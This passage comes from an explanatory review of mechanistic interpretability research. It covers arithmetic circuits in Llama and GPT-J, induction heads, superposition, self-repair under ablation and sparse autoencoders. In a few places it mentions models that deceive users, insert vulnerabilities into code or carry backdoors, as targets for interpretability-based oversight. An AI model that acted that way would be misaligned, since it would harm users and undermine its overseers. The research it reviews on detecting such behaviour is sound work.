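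These neurons can also multiply directly, whereas those in the toy networks could only approximate multiplication by applying a nonlinear function to a sum. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. On the cyclic questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one weighted sum to read the starting point and the other to read the number to add. This arrangement would let a network form the products in the angle-addition identities, although Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons compute those identities. For plain addition, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both weighted sums.

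This is one of the most detailed accounts of a computation in a language model of this size, but it covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, not ones like "four months before July". It also does not explain how 14 becomes February, the step where the model seems to make most of its mistakes.

### Clock or bag of heuristics

Before this work, researchers disagreed about how language models do even ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that they use the Clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 6 to 8 billion parameters each, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the models represent a number $a$ with nine quantities, namely the number itself and four pairs of waves:

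$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With a single wave this would trace a helix, which climbs as it goes round, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. To test it, they ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then replaced that number's activation with an approximation of the original number's activation, built from these nine quantities alone. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation, 6.1 for the best general-purpose summary of the same size, and 3.1 for a polynomial. So the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses in addition. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving $x - a = 0$.

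Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the model combines the two helices into one. They suspected it uses trigonometric identities but did not find them in the model. This gap matters because that step distinguishes a Clock from other algorithms. The Pizza networks also had circular inputs and correct outputs, but they combined the inputs differently.

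In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had examined individual neurons and found a much less elegant mechanism. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. In their account, the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and none computes the answer alone. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these neurons give 158 the highest score.

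About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic well. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic, but it accepted a match when as few as 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped, and people had written the list of heuristics in advance. The ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Sums that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics than those it got right, but the heuristics promoted the correct answer less strongly.

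The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires whenever the result ends in 4 is both a heuristic and a Fourier feature with period 10. The activity of a neuron that fires for a broad range of results looks much like one peak of a long-period wave. The 28 neurons at layer 18 fit both descriptions, because each follows a crude rule and together they locate the total on several circles. Researchers still dispute whether the rules amount to an algorithm that would work for any input. The work of Feucht and colleagues suggests that Llama's method for addition is fairly systematic. Nobody has shown the same for multiplication or division, and Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

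The neurons that Llama 3 models use for arithmetic do not depend much on how a problem is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three of these models and found a core of neurons that the models use for all three formats. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures. Because the copied activations came from a run that had reached the correct answer, the result shows that these neurons carry the answer in every format, but not what went wrong in the failed run.

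The toy account carried over in part. Large language models also represent numbers as waves, and Llama uses those waves in its computations. But Llama does not use the toy algorithm, a single rotation with the period of the task, to solve the task it seemed made for. Someone who knew only the toy result would have been right to look for Fourier features but wrong about their periods and purpose. It is still unknown whether Llama uses the Clock's identities when it computes the ordinary sum.

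### When a periodic pattern does any work

The evidence that representations carried over also needs care, because periodic patterns appear even where no computation takes place. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and in older word embeddings. They found the same spikes in a simple count of how often each number appears in a body of text. People write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to make the counts periodic.

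Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could use the pattern, for example to read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the classifiers from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For last digits, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It scored at chance on those of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM's spike was larger.

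A small example based on their proof shows how that can happen. Suppose a model represents each two-digit number by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 7 get higher values on average than numbers ending in 6, and such differences in averages produce a spike at period 10. But 17 and 26 both get the value 8, so no classifier can tell their last digits apart using that value.

Whether the useful kind of structure appears depends on the training data, the architecture and the optimiser. When Fu and colleagues moved numbers into unrelated passages of text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, the score fell to chance, though the spikes hardly changed. The LSTM learned the structure once it had a residual stream like a transformer's.

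The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affected the features it learned. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokeniser splits each number into blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry. All these runs developed clean features for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With numbers below 1,000, each of which is a single token, there is no modular problem to solve, and the representations varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. The features also depended on the number base, as training in base 15 produced features for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

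The way people write numbers largely determines which frequencies a language model uses, whereas in the toy networks the random starting weights determined this. The useful structure also grew smoothly during language training, without the late jump seen in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues likewise saw the heuristics of Pythia-6.9B build up gradually.

The Llama result may not generalize to newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answers to sums, then kept only the 11 that best matched Fourier features. These recovered about 84% of the full set's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but about 23% in Gemma4-12B, a Google model that takes both text and images. Steering by Fourier features alone made the intended number the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma,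 which is no better than chance.

Tokens may again be part of the reason, because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues found that it stores the digits it has yet to write. They took pairs of numbers with the same first digit and swapped the number stored in directions that do not affect the next digit. The model still wrote the same first digit, but in 78% of cases it then wrote the other number's second digit. The toy networks for modular addition produce a single token, so they have no later digits to store.

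In all these studies, the model also has to answer immediately. A frontier system that writes out its working or calls a calculator may not rely on these circuits for important sums.

### Induction heads, the best case of transfer

The clearest success started with tiny language models rather than networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic analyzed transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, and explained nearly completely how they work. In the two-layer models they found *induction heads*, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely.

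This takes two attention heads. Each head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position, and brings over a *value* vector from wherever they match.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "sat" now carries a note that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the final "cat", the induction head looks for positions whose note matches the current token. It finds "sat".
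3. It copies "sat" towards the output, which raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

The induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, so these heads appear in models with two layers but not in models with one. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is an algorithm rather than a table of common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that heads like these account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads.

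Olsson and colleagues found that every model they studied with more than one layer went through a short phase early in training when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. The change was abrupt enough to leave a visible bump in the training curve. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the heads went beyond literal copying and matched tokens that were only similar, which makes it plausible that they contribute to more abstract abilities.

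"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports weaker evidence for larger models. In small models without MLP layers, it rates the evidence as strong and causal, both for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and for the claim that they provide most of it. In small models with MLP layers, the evidence for the second claim is medium but still causal. In large models, it is medium and only correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

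The meaning of "induction head" also changes between small and large models. In two-layer models, researchers could read the mechanism from the weights. In larger ones, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and make the model more likely to predict that token. A head that passes this test in a large model does the same job as one in a two-layer model, but might do it in a somewhat different way.

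Later work supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced them to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are small, and the task suits induction heads unusually well, so the results are much better evidence that induction heads account for some in-context learning on ordinary text than that they account for most of it.

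Even so, researchers worked out this copying mechanism in a toy model, then looked for it in much larger ones and found it. It probably transferred so well because both the toy and the large models are trained to predict text, which is full of repetition, so copying improves their predictions. Language models don't face the same pressure to learn rotation as a network trained only on sums modulo 113, because the sums in their training text are mostly ordinary ones in decimal notation.

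### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers have also tested whether the *methods* carry over when they have no toy result to guide them. In 2023, the largest published test was on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They examined only how the model gets from the right answer's text to the right letter, not how it determines which answer is right.

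The smaller versions lacked this skill. On a standard test with four options, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32% when Lieberum and colleagues checked which answer text it ranked highest, and 26%, about chance, when it had to give a letter. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 65% and 68% respectively. Researchers therefore could not have worked out this circuit in the smaller models first, although those models may lack the skill only because such questions are rare in training data.

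Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. The residual stream is a sum, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each head and MLP layer directly added to the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions, and patching these 45 components together reproduced almost all of the model's performance. In a forum post, also called *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, they reported no fundamental failures at this scale, though the engineering was painful.

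Explaining what the components do was harder. For example, "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads identify the "Nth item in a list". On questions with options labelled A to D, they could reduce each head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without losing performance, and the queries and keys seemed to encode an item's place in the list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The two components with the largest direct contributions also had much smaller effects when patched, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

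The study's results were therefore fairly encouraging about finding components but discouraging about understanding them. The study is also old for this field. Chinchilla is far smaller than today's largest models, and the circuit covers the last stage of a task that takes one token to answer.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads is a better predictor than model size of how widely circuits spread across components. Most researchers expect circuits to spread over more components as models grow. The paper compares Pythia, a family of open models in which every head has its own queries, keys and values, with Qwen2.5, an open family in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing saves memory and is now common in large models.

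Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, choosing the most damaging each time, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of an ability. One task was to name the recipient in a short story. If Mary and John go shopping and John gives someone a mango, the model should continue with "Mary". The other tasks were to continue a repeated sequence and to recall facts that every model in the family knew.

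| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is large, and size has no consistent effect within either. If this held up, it would be good news, because circuits would not have to become more diffuse as models grow.

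There are several reasons to doubt that this finding will hold up in its current form. The families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and they received differently worded prompts for factual recall. The counts are not fully comparable, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven heads at once. They also depend heavily on the choice of examples. For Pythia-6.9B, the count for facts is 93 on the shared list but only 4 on the longer list of facts that this particular model knows. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper gives a count of one in its table and eight in its text.

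The location of the damage is more worrying. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the very first layer. A head there sees only the tokens themselves, so it can hardly have worked out who gave the mango to whom. More likely, removing it spoils the input to every later layer, which would hurt performance even if the head did neither task itself. Venkatesh checked that removing a randomly chosen head from the middle of the network did no harm, but that does not rule out this explanation.

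To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train matched models with and without shared keys and values, then check that the few heads they find are both necessary and sufficient for the task. The comparison also only covers models up to 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of Chinchilla.

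## What makes a large model harder to take apart

If circuits don't necessarily spread out as models grow, the number of weights may not be the main problem. A frontier system differs from a network that adds modulo 113 in four other ways. It may represent far more features than it has dimensions. Nobody can write down its task. Many mechanisms run at once, and some of them compensate when researchers remove others. The behaviour that matters for safety takes thousands of passes through the network. Not all of these obstacles get worse as the number of parameters grows, and the best recent evidence suggests that backup mechanisms become less of an obstacle.

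### More features than dimensions

The modular addition network had more dimensions than it needed, because it used only a handful of sines and cosines. A language model needs features for a huge number of people, places and topics, most of which are absent from any given sentence. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a network could fit them all in through *superposition*, which means storing more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

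Their toy model squeezes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction assigned to feature $i$. The list $b$ holds adjustable offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Elhage and colleagues generated the feature values artificially, making each one zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

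In the smallest case, two features share a single number. Take $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$, so that one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down:

| Feature values | Stored number | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Recovery is perfect as long as only one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel, which is called *interference*. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A network that stores only the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, which gives an average loss of $p/3$. A network that stores both makes errors only when both are present, and its average loss is $p^2/3$. With $p = 0.05$,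 sharing reduces the average loss by a factor of 20.

The same trade-off applies to any number of features. For inputs with one feature present at full strength, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of storing features badly, and the second is the cost of interference. If two directions point away from each other, their product $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative and ReLU erases the interference. A negative offset can erase small positive overlaps too. Without ReLU, overlaps in either direction would cost something, and storing more features than dimensions would never pay.

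Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Networks can also compute with features stored this way. A network without superposition needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of one feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Elhage and colleagues gave 40 neurons the task for 100 features, and more of the neurons became polysemantic as the features became rarer.

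Neurons are therefore no longer natural units for reverse engineering the network, and nobody knows how many features there are to find. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the list of features. Even with the right list, some apparent connections between features would be side effects of their overlapping directions. Researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2025, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, that a global analysis of a model may be possible only if these "interference weights" can be ignored.

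The idea that large models use superposition is an extrapolation from toy models. Elhage and colleagues could observe superposition in their toy models because they had chosen the features, but the features of a real model aren't known in advance. Their main evidence from real networks was that polysemantic neurons are common, and that an image network had more of them in later layers, where features are probably rarer. This evidence is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish it, and some researchers now think the problem was misdiagnosed.

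It is also unclear whether larger models have more superposition. Elhage and colleagues left open whether it would disappear with enough scale, stay proportionate or grow. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the loss of toy models with strong superposition fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Directions that are close to random would be expected to produce this pattern, because the average squared overlap between random directions is 1 over the number of dimensions. If language models behave similarly, a model with more dimensions would still have superposition, but any two features would interfere with each other less.

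*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier for people to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than a network from almost a decade earlier. Since size had no measurable effect, the newest models' design or training may be the reason.

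### No known algorithm and no full list of inputs

Nanda and colleagues knew what task their network performed, which helped them recognise trigonometric identities in its weights. Nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for judging whether a user is joking or whether a change to a program is safe. In a large model, researchers have to find the algorithm and work out what problem it solves at the same time.

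Researchers also have to choose which prompts to study, and their choice can make a model look simpler than it is. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers saw a convincing pattern in the sentences that strongly activated one neuron. On a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

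Superposition could produce the same illusion. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a network store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features in each set always occurred together. The network made the directions within each set almost perpendicular and let the two sets overlap. Someone who studied only inputs from one set would see ten clean features and no superposition. The interference would appear only when features from both sets were present, which an attacker or an unusual situation might well cause.

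*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short post, lists inputs on which recent explanations of neurons may fail, including gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and documents that developers emphasised in training, such as a model's constitution. The post reports no experiments, but it sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

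A complete list of features would not solve this problem, because features occur in combinations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected ordering as

$$\text{active features} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{features} \ll \text{patterns of active features}$$

With 10,000 features of which 20 are active at a time, there are about $4 \times 10^{61}$ patterns.

The lack of a specification becomes a bigger obstacle as the range of things a model can do grows. The number of parameters matters indirectly, since larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, but even a small general-purpose chatbot has no specification.

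### Mechanisms that compensate for one another

Ablation, or removing part of a network, understates that part's importance if the rest of the network compensates for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such compensation in a language model recalling facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it in many later layers of different models, though it was partial and noisy. Some parts therefore seemed unimportant when researchers removed them, even though they were critical by other measures.

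It is tempting to picture spare parts that switch on after damage, but a network never encounters this kind of damage in training, so it is odd that it would have them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues turned the signal in these neurons down gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much other parts supported the right verdict. Within the normal range of the signal, the support from a part $r$ followed a straight line:

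$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it indicates the opposite answer. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part is a *counterweight*, which always pushes against the main signal. Suppose the main neuron adds 2 points to the right answer's score and a counterweight takes away 0.5. Deleting the neuron also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 2, even though nothing new has switched on.

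Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had held back. They had selected the parts for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The strength of each coupling correlated with a measure computed from the weights alone, so researchers might be able to anticipate compensation before they remove anything.

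Larger models may also compensate less for removed parts. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used a task in which a model must name the recipient in a short story. In six Pythia models, they removed attention heads that fetch the right name. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 points to the right name's lead over the wrong one. The rest of the network made up the entire loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but 0.38 of the 0.5 points stayed lost in the 12-billion-parameter model.

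Much of the difference came from attention heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to give. They reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 points in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second model family. Still, this is one circuit in fairly old models, and the largest is tiny by current standards.

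Even if each backup is weaker, finding all of them takes longer in a larger model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method in which researchers remove a known circuit and look for heads whose contribution then grows. To confirm that such a head is a backup, they remove the circuit again while holding the head at its normal output, and check whether performance drops further. This works when they already know the main circuit. Otherwise, they would have to try combinations of heads, and Chinchilla's 5,120 heads form about 13 million pairs and 22 billion groups of three.

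### Long texts and tools

An AI agent that works for hours makes many thousands of passes through its model, one for each token it writes, and each token becomes input to later passes. Its next action may depend on a note it made 50,000 tokens earlier, or on a web page it opened. An explanation of a single pass doesn't cover why the agent wrote that note or opened that page.

Each forward pass also gets bigger. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that several commercial systems accept prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. A standard attention head can connect each position to itself and to every earlier one, so the number of possible connections per head grows from 6 for the three-token prompts of modular addition to about 8 billion for 128,000 tokens.

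Some of the extra computation is easy to inspect, because the agent's notes are in ordinary language and its software can log every tool use. Researchers could follow a plan from the agent's written reasoning alone if that reasoning reflected what drives its decisions. When the text might be misleading, they need evidence from inside the network, and they have to connect many passes through it, where small errors in each explanation can add up. This obstacle depends more on how people use a model than on its size, so a small model running in the same software would present it too.

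### Can a terabyte-sized model have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a complete account of a large model may be out of reach however good the methods become. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough to describe what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built something far simpler. Shortening an explanation also tends to discard rare cases, where many of the risks lie. They conclude that researchers should study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule.

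The toy models support the first part of this argument. In the modular addition network, the MLP layer alone has more than 131,000 weights, yet a few formulas describe most of what it does. But such a short explanation was possible because the task has a short rule, which one line of code can carry out in place of the whole network. Decades of attempts to write such rules for language produced nothing close to a modern model.

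*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives one mathematical version of the argument. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour. Any explanation substantially shorter than that program must be wrong on some inputs, since otherwise it would itself be a shorter program with the same behaviour. This follows almost from the definition, and it doesn't show whether the errors matter, since an explanation could be wrong about a typo or about a backdoor. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers them all.

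Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. Leaving out smaller terms, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\text{length of explanation}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)]$$

where $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct output $Y$ for input $X$, and $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $X$ into $Y$. The idea is that a perfect explanation lets anyone calculate the model's probabilities, and good probabilities make it possible to store the correct output in very little space. If the correct outputs are complex, then either the model predicts them poorly or the explanation is long.

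This limit is weaker than it sounds, because an output is never much more complex than its own text. For a one-page answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a page, and it doesn't show that a terabyte-sized model needs a terabyte-sized one. It also applies only to explanations that are exactly right, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining just the parts that matter for an application.

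The informal argument is therefore stronger than the theorems. Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people designed neural networks and can inspect them completely, and that biologists study much messier systems without being deterred. This is a good reason to keep trying, but biologists don't have a complete account of any animal either.

An explanation does not have to be short if machines can search and check it. At one byte per weight, a manual as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, or roughly 2.8 million novels. Nobody would read it all. Instead, a safety team would ask a question, such as what makes the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and software would retrieve the relevant entries. The manual could include all the rare cases that a summary would leave out.

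A searchable catalogue of a large model's mechanisms would help only if the model divides into parts that make sense separately. Strong interference between features could make every entry depend on thousands of others, and then retrieving a few would not help. The search must also be reliable, because people can't tell a missing entry from a mechanism that doesn't exist. Finally, people need a way to trust the answer without repeating the work. Mathematicians can do this for very long proofs because the theorem is stated precisely and a computer can check each step. "This model will not deceive its users" is not yet that precise, and someone would have to define deception in terms of the model's computations before a computer could check it.

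## Sparse dictionaries and the circuit maps built from them

The best-known attempt to catalogue the contents of a large model uses *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train on the large model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. By 2024, researchers had applied SAEs to production models, and in 2025 they used a related kind of dictionary to map how a model arrives at a single answer.

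### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, an activation alone does not determine which features are present. In two dimensions, for example, infinitely many mixtures of three directions give the same point. The problem becomes solvable if only a few features are present at a time, because an SAE can then search for a mixture that uses few of them. Finding the best such mixture is computationally intractable in general. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose a weak method because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

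An SAE has two layers. The *encoder* computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation $x$, and the *decoder* adds up the features' directions to rebuild $x$. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W^{dec}_i$$

and training minimises the average of

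$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes active features. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long vectors.

An invented model has two numbers per activation, and its SAE has three features, "bridges", "Python code" and "French", with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. At the word "Gate" in "the Golden Gate", the activation is (0.9, 0.1). The encoder's sums are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54, so ReLU leaves only "bridges" active. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The missing 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The missing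 part might be noise, or it might be a weak signal of something the dictionary has no feature for.

The penalty also distorts the features the SAE does find. If the encoder gave "bridges" a value of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the error would rise to 0.0125 but the penalty would fall to 0.085, so the total would drop to 0.0975. Training therefore pulls all activations towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with a method called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero.

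An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers, or language models they use, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they described as roughly the simplest language model that nobody understood. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the MLP layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Many of its features had a single recognisable subject, such as Arabic script. But they found no satisfactory numerical measure of whether an SAE had worked.

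Templeton and colleagues moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Anthropic turned this feature up to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Other features concerned backdoors in code, deception and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the presence of these features, since a model needs to represent lying to understand a novel.

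The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" also overstates how specific the feature is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The label is accurate for the strongest activations, which may be enough for a monitor that triggers only on those, but it is a poor basis for explaining a computation in which weak activations also matter.

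Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. They also largely solved the problem of dead features, which never activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, compared with 65% of the 34 million in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The GPT-4 dictionary therefore had about 15 million working features, while the Claude dictionary had about 12 million.

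These results showed that SAEs can work on large models, but not that a dictionary could be complete with a reasonable amount of compute. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that adding features reduced the error more slowly in those models.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE identifies the features present at one point in the network, but an explanation must also show how features at one layer produce those at the next. The MLP layers make this hard because each neuron's nonlinear function mixes the contributions of many features.

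A *transcoder* replaces the MLP layer instead of describing its activations. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input, again using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then read a feature's direct effect on a later feature from the transcoder's weights.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature tends to turn up again and again. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature was about Copenhagen. They therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

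$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\,a^{\ell'}$$

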